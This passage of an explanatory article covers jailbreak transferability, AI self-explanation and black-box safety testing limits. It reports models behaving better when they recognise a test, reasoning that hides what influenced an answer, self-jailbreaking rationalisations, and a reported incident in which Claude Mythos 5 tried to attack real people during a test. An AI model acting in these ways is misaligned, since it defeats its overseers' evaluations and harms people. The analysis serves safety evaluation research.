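Researchers could choose between rival explanations by testing their predictions. If the attack worked partly by making the request look like programming, a version that kept the privileged mode but didn't mention software should activate the code concept less and succeed less often. Researchers would need the model's weights to check the activations, but they could measure the success rate just by sending prompts.

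## Can open models or the model's own account explain a closed model?

Researchers need a model's weights to look for the internal causes of a jailbreak, as LOCA does. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can study an open model instead, but the explanation they find applies to the closed model only if both fail for the same reason. They can also ask the closed model why it complied, but its answer explains the jailbreak only if that answer depends on what produced the original reply.

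### When attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was developed on. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when attacks transfer. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its ten replies, and the prompt succeeded if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

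They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they took the activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they tend to have the same neighbours. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all prompt–neighbour pairs in models $A$ and $B$, then

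$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

Two models that share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt have a similarity of 50/150, or one third.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They compared prompts that succeeded on the second model with prompts that failed on it. Their score is the chance that a successful prompt was stronger on the first model than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores were generally higher when the two models were more similar. No very similar pair had a low score, though some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Similarity and score were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights. The team compared the models at the layer where similarity best predicted transfer, which probably makes the result look a little stronger than it is.

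To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers made pairs of models more similar by training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's replies to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs they trained, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then did better on the teacher. The teacher never changed, but training altered which prompts worked on the student, so success on the student better predicted success on the teacher.

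This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training also taught the student to write like the teacher, which may have affected transfer apart from the similarity of their activations. One abstract of the study, retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), states that raising similarity "causally increases transfer". The conference version has "systematically" instead, which is a safer claim. It also reports that attacks using a persona transfer far more often than ciphers. An outsider therefore has better grounds for using an open model to explain a closed model's response to a persona attack than to a cipher, although none of the 20 models in the study was closed.

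### What a shared failure shows

If the same attack works on an open model and a closed one, they are more likely to share a weakness. How much more likely depends on how often the attack would succeed for some other reason:

$$\frac{P(\text{same cause}\mid\text{both fail})}{P(\text{different cause}\mid\text{both fail})}=\frac{P(\text{same cause})}{P(\text{different cause})}\times\frac{P(\text{closed model fails}\mid\text{same cause})}{P(\text{closed model fails}\mid\text{different cause})}$$

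Suppose an attack works on an open model, and a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a closed model has the same weakness. If it does, the attack has a 90% chance of working on it. If the attack also works on 60% of models with a different weakness, success on the closed model raises the probability of a shared cause only to 60%. If it works on just 10% of them, the probability rises to 90%. An attack that works on nearly every model is therefore weak evidence that the two models fail for the same reason.

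Even perfect agreement in behaviour would not settle the question. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved this for a simple kind of network that computes activations $\phi(x)$ and multiplies them by fixed weights $w$. A second network can transform the activations with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjust its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w,\qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

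For example, one network might have the activations (2, 5) and output the first number, while the other stores them as (5, 2) and outputs the second. Both output 2, and they agree on every other input too, so any input that fools one will fool the other. But adding 1 to the first activation in each network raises the first network's output to 3 and leaves the second's at 2.

Something similar happens in real language models. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of numbers that are fed directly into a model in place of words. These usually worked on the model they were optimised on and failed on others, even those with the same number of activations per token. An explanation that refers to particular activations in an open model may therefore have no counterpart in a closed one. An explanation based on the input, such as "the request looks like programming", is more likely to apply to both.

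Text attacks can transfer from one model to another, but not reliably. In one study, researchers optimised text attacks against pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100% across those models. The researchers found some evidence that attacks transfer better between models built on the same language model, but outsiders often don't know how a closed model relates to an open one. A guardrail on the closed product can also hide a weakness that the two models share.

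Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, made two open models unsafe by training them on harmful replies, rewarding them for harmful replies of their own, or editing their weights to suppress a refusal direction. All three methods led to nearly the maximum harmfulness score of 5. Yet the rewarded models still recognized that the requests were against policy about as well as the originals did, while the models trained on harmful replies largely lost that ability.

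An instruction to reflect on safety first also affected the two Qwen 2.5 7B models differently. It cut the rewarded model's harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0, but cut the score of the model trained on harmful replies only from 4.8 to 4.1. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores fell to 2.7 and 2.5, so the difference did not hold for both base models. Kabir and Tiganj changed weights rather than prompts, but their results show that two models can give similarly harmful replies and still need different repairs.

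### Predicting success from a capability gap

A tester can also borrow a statistical trend from open models without assuming anything about their internals. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 target models, testing more than 600 attacker–target pairs. The attackers wrote prompts using four known methods, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the team kept the result of the most successful method.

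They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the attack success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=k\,\delta+b$$

For the typical target, $k$ was 1.73 and $b$ was −0.79. With these values, an attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scored 80% and the target 50%, the attacker would succeed on about 83% of requests, or about 4% if the scores were reversed.

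The curve from the open Qwen 2.5 models closely matched the results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which Panfilov and colleagues had not used to fit it. This prediction from open models succeeded, but every closed model in the test was more capable than every attacker, so the test covered only one side of the curve. Four early Llama models also resisted attacks much better than their exam scores implied, and the team suspects safety training was the reason.

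The curve can't explain why a particular attack works on a particular request. It uses only two exam scores, so it gives the same forecast for a fraud request and a weapons request, however each is worded. If a closed model grants one and refuses the other, something other than those scores must explain the difference.

The cause of the trend is also unclear. More capable models may recognise harmful intent better, or they may simply be newer and have had more safety training. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure the computing power used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose it.

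### Why a model can give a reason that wasn't the cause

Testers can instead ask the closed model to explain its own behavior. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical instructions and, when asked why, replies that the user had claimed to be a nurse. Like any reply, this explanation is a probable continuation of the conversation, which includes the claim. The model's training text also contains many explanations of why people and AI systems make exceptions for professionals. Someone who had only read the transcript could have given the same explanation, and the model might have given it even if the claim had made no difference.

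*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' explanations with those of human participants in Nisbett and Wilson's classic 1977 experiments, who confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

A model's explanation may be true even if the model could have guessed it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate and depend causally on the internal state it describes. The state must influence the report from inside the model, so inferring the state from the model's own earlier output doesn't count. The report must also come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

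These conditions follow a definition by Lindsey, whose *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a true statement that isn't introspection. A model can correctly call itself a transformer, the usual design for a language model, because it learned the phrase in training. To explain a jailbreak, a tester mainly needs the first two conditions, since an account that doesn't depend on the cause can be right only by luck or good guessing.

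### Is written reasoning more reliable?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can influence the answer, but it can also omit some of the influences on that answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often this happens. Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young took the hint to be the cause and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

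This happened in 10,276 cases, and a judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge a claim that they had given the hinted answer before (35.5%), and next least likely to acknowledge an expert's opinion (53.9%). Both resemble techniques people use to persuade models, so written reasoning may be especially incomplete when a tester is studying persuasion.

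The exact rates depend on the scoring method. A second method gave 82.6% overall, and for Qwen3.5-27B the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

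The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the models were prompted to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint again. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements. Outsiders are often in a similar position with closed models, because providers may show only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary omits an influence, the outsider can't tell whether the reasoning omitted it too.

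*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the reasoning would be incomplete but not false if the hint drew the model's attention to one option and the written steps then caused it to choose that option.

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

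The same test could be useful for jailbreaks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models whose reasoning identifies a request as harmful and then rationalises answering it. The rationalisation seems to cause the failure, but the model might have answered without it. Researchers could check this by deleting those sentences and letting the model continue. They can do this with an open model, but providers of closed models seldom let users edit the reasoning.

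### Can models predict or observe themselves?

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent the requests in new conversations. Each request came in three wordings. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

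Most of these requests were easy to predict because the model always answered or always refused them. On requests with mixed results, accuracy was between 55.6% and 78.8%. With three replies per request, a mixed result is usually two to one, so always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. The two Claude models beat that by 8 to 12 points, GPT-5.2 roughly matched it, and Llama did no better. Gondil also takes the fact that hardly any requests had refusal rates between 40% and 60% as a sign of sharp boundaries, but three replies can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

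Predicting a refusal also doesn't require knowing its cause. A person could guess that a model will refuse to help build a bomb. Gondil didn't test whether another model could predict the refusals equally well.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows why that comparison matters by re-examining other evidence for introspection. In one earlier experiment, models predicted from examples how far their activations would favour a fact they knew over a false statement in the prompt. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only two words from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50% and 57% respectively. The models could therefore have reached their scores without access to their own activations.

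Singh and colleagues also questioned an experiment in which Lindsey added a concept's direction to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything, which they sometimes did. Singh and colleagues tried this on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported the prompt's influence as tampering with their activations, even after instructions explaining the difference. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's original model, because Anthropic doesn't make it available to outsiders.

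Some self-reports are more reliable. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices that gave each feature a randomly generated importance. The models then reported those importances accurately, although they could not have inferred the random values from general knowledge. But they may have been recalling something stored in training rather than observing the decision as they made it.

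*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals. Models were trained to explain which role-play instructions would make them refuse, using explanations based on the original model's behaviour. Their explanations still matched their own behaviour better than they matched the original model's. But the models never learned to predict when an instruction would turn an answer into a refusal, because such instructions were so rare in the training data. A tester asking about an unusual refusal would therefore get little help from them.

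### A new prediction for each substitute

Repeating an attack on the closed model tests only whether the attack transfers. To test an explanation borrowed from an open model, the tester needs a case where that explanation and its rivals predict different results. For instance, the firearms attack on Llama seemed to work partly by making the request look like programming. If it works on a closed model for the same reason, replacing the software-related text with equally long text on another subject should make the attack less successful there too. If the success rate only falls from 60% to 58%, the attack probably works on the closed model for a different reason. A fall to 20% would support the explanation, and the tester could then check whether adding software-related text also helps with other requests that the closed model refuses.

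A model's own account also needs to be tested. *Self-CTRL* (2026) argues that a model's general description of its refusals is informative only if it predicts how the model responds to specific requests. In the nurse example, the tester can compare compliance with and without the claim. If the model complies equally often, its account was wrong. If compliance drops from 60% to 10% when the claim is removed, the claim mattered, but a good guess would have predicted that too. The tester can therefore give the transcript to a second model, ask it for an explanation, and run further tests on requests where the two explanations predict different results. The closed model's account is more useful than an outsider's guess only if it predicts those results better.

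## What can black-box test results prove?

Black-box tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. A single harmful reply proves that the tested system can produce one, but no number of refusals proves that it can't, because the next try could end differently.

Proving a failure still takes care. Someone has to read the reply, because automated judges flag many harmless ones, and the tester has to record which system answered and when. Repeating the attack guards against mistakes. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure reports and reproduces a nonexistent failure 1% of the time, a system that can produce the harmful reply is up to 100 times as likely to yield a reproduced failure as one that can't. A real failure that happens once in a thousand tries is hard to reproduce, so a tester should keep the original reply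 and report how many tries it took.

### What a clean test shows

Clean results can't prove that a system never fails, but they do limit how often it fails. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ on each independent try. The chance of $n$ tries without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of 299 clean tries is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. Any higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. A tester who sees 299 clean tries can therefore rule out failure rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For any number of clean tries, the upper limit is

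$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean tries | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.00% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The 520 tries match the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined. A perfect score on 520 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of about one in 174. At that rate, a service could fail about 5,700 times in a million requests of that kind.

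The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass this cleanly no more than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, since that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

The limit assumes that the tries are independent, but the prompts in a benchmark often come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the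 formula is only an approximation. Sending one prompt 299 times is an extreme case, because the results give an upper limit on the failure rate for that prompt but almost no information about others.

A judge that misses failures also makes the limit too low. If it catches 80% of harmful replies, 299 clean verdicts support an upper limit of 1.25% instead of 1%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of requests in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Most real queries are harmless, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

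### How much a clean test should change someone's mind

An upper limit doesn't help to choose between two failure rates that both lie below it. This matters because developers often report that a new model has halved the rate of some harm. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, calculates how strongly a clean test favours the lower of two rates. If $p_u$ is the higher rate and $p_s$ the lower one, the likelihood ratio for $n$ clean tries is

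$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate, and a ratio near zero means it strongly favours the lower rate. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

A run of 520 prompts without a failure is 0.77 times as likely with a failure rate of 0.1% as with one of 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, down from 50%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to 7%.

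If a model's failure rate is 1%, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing none would be surprising. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number is only about half a failure, so a test with no failures is likely at that rate or any lower one.

The 14-to-1 ratio only compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A system with a 0.5% failure rate would pass all 520 prompts just 7% of the time, so passing them all is also some evidence that the true rate is below 0.5%.

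One failure in 520 prompts proves that a system can fail, but what it implies about the failure rate depends on which rates are plausible. If the plausible rates are 0.5% and 1%, the result counts in the system's favour. It favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would usually produce more failures. If the plausible rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

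How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Kaur shows that the regulator should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less before approving release. Reaching that ratio takes the following numbers of clean, independent prompts.

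| Rates to tell apart | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 92,097 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that a tester could manage at most 100,000 independent trials, and concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify that the rarest harms are absent. That limit is debatable. The Wharton persuasion study ran 126,000 conversations, though they covered only 84 combinations of substance, persuasion principle and prompt version. Collecting many replies is easier than writing independent prompts and judging the replies accurately.

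### Attacks that work on every model

The same reasoning applies to a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the team gets a harmful reply from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it gets one from an acceptably safe model. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur uses invented rates to show how much the second number matters.

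| Success on an unsafe model | Success on a safe model | Attempts, all unsuccessful | Evidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | None |

All three procedures have the same attack success rate on unsafe models. But if a procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, neither a success nor a failure helps a tester tell which kind of model they have.

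An attack might appear to succeed on a safe model because the judge counts harmless material as harmful. With enough attempts, a red team using such a judge would report success against almost any model. But if someone reads the replies and finds harmful material, that proves the model can produce it, whether or not the attack works on other models.

To learn $q_1$, a red team can try its procedure on a model it knows is unsafe. Outsiders could use an open model with its safety training removed. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Without that number, a red team's failure to break a new model could mean that the model is strong or that the team is weak. The team also needs to estimate $q_0$, which is harder because someone must first establish that a reference model is acceptably safe.

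An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has made one independent attempt. A second would start again from the beginning, ideally with a different person. Counting each prompt as a separate attempt makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### A trigger the tester never meets

The calculations so far assume that a system fails at a steady rate on the kind of requests in the test. A model might instead fail only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be about such a model.

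A trigger can be an ordinary condition, not just something secret or malicious. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly on dry roads and then sell to someone in a snowy region, so snow is rare in the tests but common in use.

Suppose one model is always safe and another gives the same replies except when the trigger is present. The trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of the test prompts and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones. The tester sends $m$ randomly chosen test prompts and then estimates how much harm the model will do in real use.

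The chance that the tester never meets the trigger is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. When that happens, any given set of replies is equally likely to come from either model, so no analysis of the replies can tell the models apart.

In real use, however, the unsafe model's average harm is higher than the safe model's by at least $\delta L$, where $L$ is the extra harm from an input with the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

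The tester has to give one estimate without knowing which model it describes. If the estimate lies between the two true values, its distances from them add up to the whole gap, and if it lies outside them, they add up to more. The error averaged over the two models is therefore at least half the gap whenever the trigger stays hidden. Srivastava's proof uses a looser step and guarantees only a quarter of the gap:

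$$\text{expected error on the worse-estimated model}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the tester sends 1,000 prompts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger. The chance that none contains it is $0.9999^{1000}$, or 90.5%, so the expected error is at least $0.226\,\delta L$. If the trigger appears in 10% of real prompts and always causes harm, the expected error is at least 2.3 percentage points. A tester with 1,000 clean results would probably report a harm rate near 0%, which is right for the safe model but about 10 percentage points too low for the model with the trigger.

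By the rule of three, the tester would need about 30,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger. The trigger is dangerous because it can be more common in real use than in the test. If it were equally rare in both, missing it would mean missing a harm rate of only 0.01%.

### Testers who adapt

Skilled testers choose each prompt based on earlier replies rather than at random. To account for this, Srivastava constructs a model whose triggers are scattered at random across all possible inputs. Each new prompt then has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, whatever the tester has already learned. The chance of finding a trigger within $m$ prompts is at most $m\varepsilon$. If 1 in 10,000 inputs is a trigger, 1,000 prompts have at most a 10% chance of finding one.

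For this model, the guaranteed error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon)$$

In the same example, with $L=1$, this is about two thousandths of a percentage point. The formula contains $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$ because random scattering makes the triggers about as rare in real use as in the test. The result shows that skill can't help a tester find such triggers, but the harm the tester misses is very small on average.

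A third result combines hidden triggers with frequent harm, but only in a model that someone has designed that way. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. An input is a trigger only if two of its parts match under this function. Whoever holds the key can make every real input a trigger, so $\delta$ is 1. A tester without the key has to guess, and has only a negligible chance of finding a trigger in any feasible number of guesses.

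The proof only works if the tester cannot run the function, since otherwise they could easily compute a matching pair. It also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved.

These worst-case results concern models that someone could construct. They don't estimate how often actual models have triggers, and Srivastava says explicitly that they don't imply typical models behave this way. They also assume that the unsafe model is indistinguishable from the safe one on every input except the trigger. Ordinary weaknesses probably affect related inputs too. A model that often grants fraud requests in one fictional setting may occasionally grant them in a similar one, and a tester who notices that failure can try more prompts like it. The theorems rule out a general guarantee from black-box tests, but they don't show how well skilled testers do against the models that companies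 sell.

### When the model recognises a test

A sign that a conversation is real can also act as a trigger. Some models show evaluation awareness, which means they recognise that they may be under test. If a model behaves well when it recognises a test and worse otherwise, the conditions for its bad behaviour are rare in tests and common in real use. This is the pattern in Srivastava's first result, and a tester can't fix the problem just by sending more test prompts.

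The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

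This figure doesn't show whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real conversations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore examine both whether a model tends to distinguish the two and whether it can.

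The 96% figure still limits what a clean result can show. Suppose a tester gets 1,000 clean runs, and the model considers the possibility of a test in 960 of them. All 1,000 runs support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, but the 40 runs without any sign of suspicion support an upper limit of 7.2%. The tester can claim the 0.3% limit for use in which the model doesn't suspect a test only by arguing that suspicion doesn't affect the failure rate.

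*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits linked an internal recognition of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A clean result would be misleading if the model chose to be more careful because it recognised the test, but it would matter much less if the model chose to mention the test and carry on as before.

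Asking a model whether it is being tested is an unreliable way to check whether it can tell. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, asked 11 open models to classify 400 descriptions of tests and real use. Several models did no better than guessing, although a probe trained on their activations could partly separate the two cases. The 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model answered correctly 47.5% of the time, while the probe scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This comparison favors the probe because Manek reports its score at the best layer for each model. One small Gemma model's answers did about as well as the probe. The probe shows that the information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it.

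A tester can get better evidence from a controlled experiment by sending the same tasks with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. A difference would prove that the signs affect the model's behavior. If there is no difference, the model may ignore the signs, or it may treat both versions as tests.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack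 would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may do the same harm outside a test.

### Different aims, the same replies

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of testing. Under either explanation, a model would be expected to behave well in a test it recognises, so good results in such tests can't show which explanation is right.

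Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this. A test can cover only a finite set of possible conversations. Two models with different aims may give each reply with the same probability in all of those conversations but behave differently in others. Any set of test results is then as likely from one model as from the other, so no scoring method can distinguish them better than a coin toss, even if the same tests are repeated.

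The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that two models can match on everything in the test and differ elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional rather than universal. Whether it matters for a particular model depends on how likely such a hidden difference is, which the theorem doesn't cover.

To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied this. Ordinary training on examples was enough to produce the difference, but Santos-Grueiro chose the examples to produce it, so the experiment doesn't show that a commercial model would develop the same habit by accident.

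An invented example in the same paper explains why the reason for a failure can matter. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails mark the safe bridge, but in real use they are missing half the time. Three agents pass every test:

- one avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails;
- one relies on the guardrails to find its way, and gets lost without them;
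- one aims to take as few steps as possible, and treats missing guardrails as a sign that it can risk a shortcut through the lava.

The test results are the same for all three agents. Removing the guardrails would expose two of them, but a tester who recorded only whether an agent touched lava couldn't tell which had lost its way and which had taken a shortcut. The agent that gets lost needs practice without guardrails. The same practice might stop the other agent from taking shortcuts, or might only teach it to look for a different sign.

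In Santos-Grueiro's account, black-box tests can still find failures, measure how a system responds to known attacks, and bound how often it fails under stated conditions. That is enough for many decisions. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives customers dangerous medical advice doesn't need to know the chatbot's aims, as long as the test resembles what customers ask.

The paper also gives a formula for how much that resemblance helps. Let $Z$ stand for everything the model can observe, and $R$ for whether it is in a test or in real use. If $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of replies, then

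$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

where $I(Z;R)$ is the amount of information that $Z$ carries about $R$. If the model's input contains no clue about the setting, $I$ is zero and the model must behave the same way in both.

By the same reasoning, the harder it is to tell tests from real use, the less the model's failure rates in the two settings can differ. Suppose half of the cases are tests, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the model sees, would classify 55% of cases correctly. The failure rates could then differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the guesser were right 75% of the time, they could differ by up to 50 points. Tests built from real conversations should therefore support stronger claims than tests that are easy to recognise. But nobody knows how well the best possible guesser would do, and the model might be able to recognise tests that people can't.

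### Which claims the results support

The table assumes that the tester has recorded which system answered and checked the judge's verdicts.

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The system can give this harmful reply | Established by one confirmed failure | A person has read the reply |
| The system has given this reply more than once | Established by a repeated failure | The tester has kept every reply |
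| Changing this feature alters the failure rate on these requests | Supported within limits | Matched prompts, enough tries, and a system that stays the same during the test |
| The system fails on fewer than 1% of requests like these | Supported within limits by 299 clean tries | Independent tries and a judge that misses few failures |
| One system fails half as often as another | Supported within limits | About 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
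| The system resists skilled attackers | Supported within limits | Attackers who usually succeed on unsafe models and rarely on safe ones |
| The system will behave as well in real use | Supported within limits | Test requests that resemble real ones, and little effect from evaluation awareness |
| The system fails less than once in 100,000 requests | Usually out of reach | About 300,000 clean, independent tries |
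| No attack or trigger will ever make the system fail | Out of reach | Every possible input would need testing |
| The model refuses because it has safe aims | Out of reach | Different aims can produce the same replies |

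## Does access to the internals give better answers?

Black-box tests leave some questions open, including what caused a failure and whether a hidden trigger exists. A tester who could look inside the model or read the developer's records might answer them. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits require such access, and much of the later debate starts from their paper. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send prompts and read summary documents.

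### The 2024 argument

A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger. Their choice of prompts also affects the results. A developer who knows the prompts can correct those particular answers and leave the flaw in place. When auditors find a failure, they learn little about how to fix it. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but that may not fix the underlying problem.

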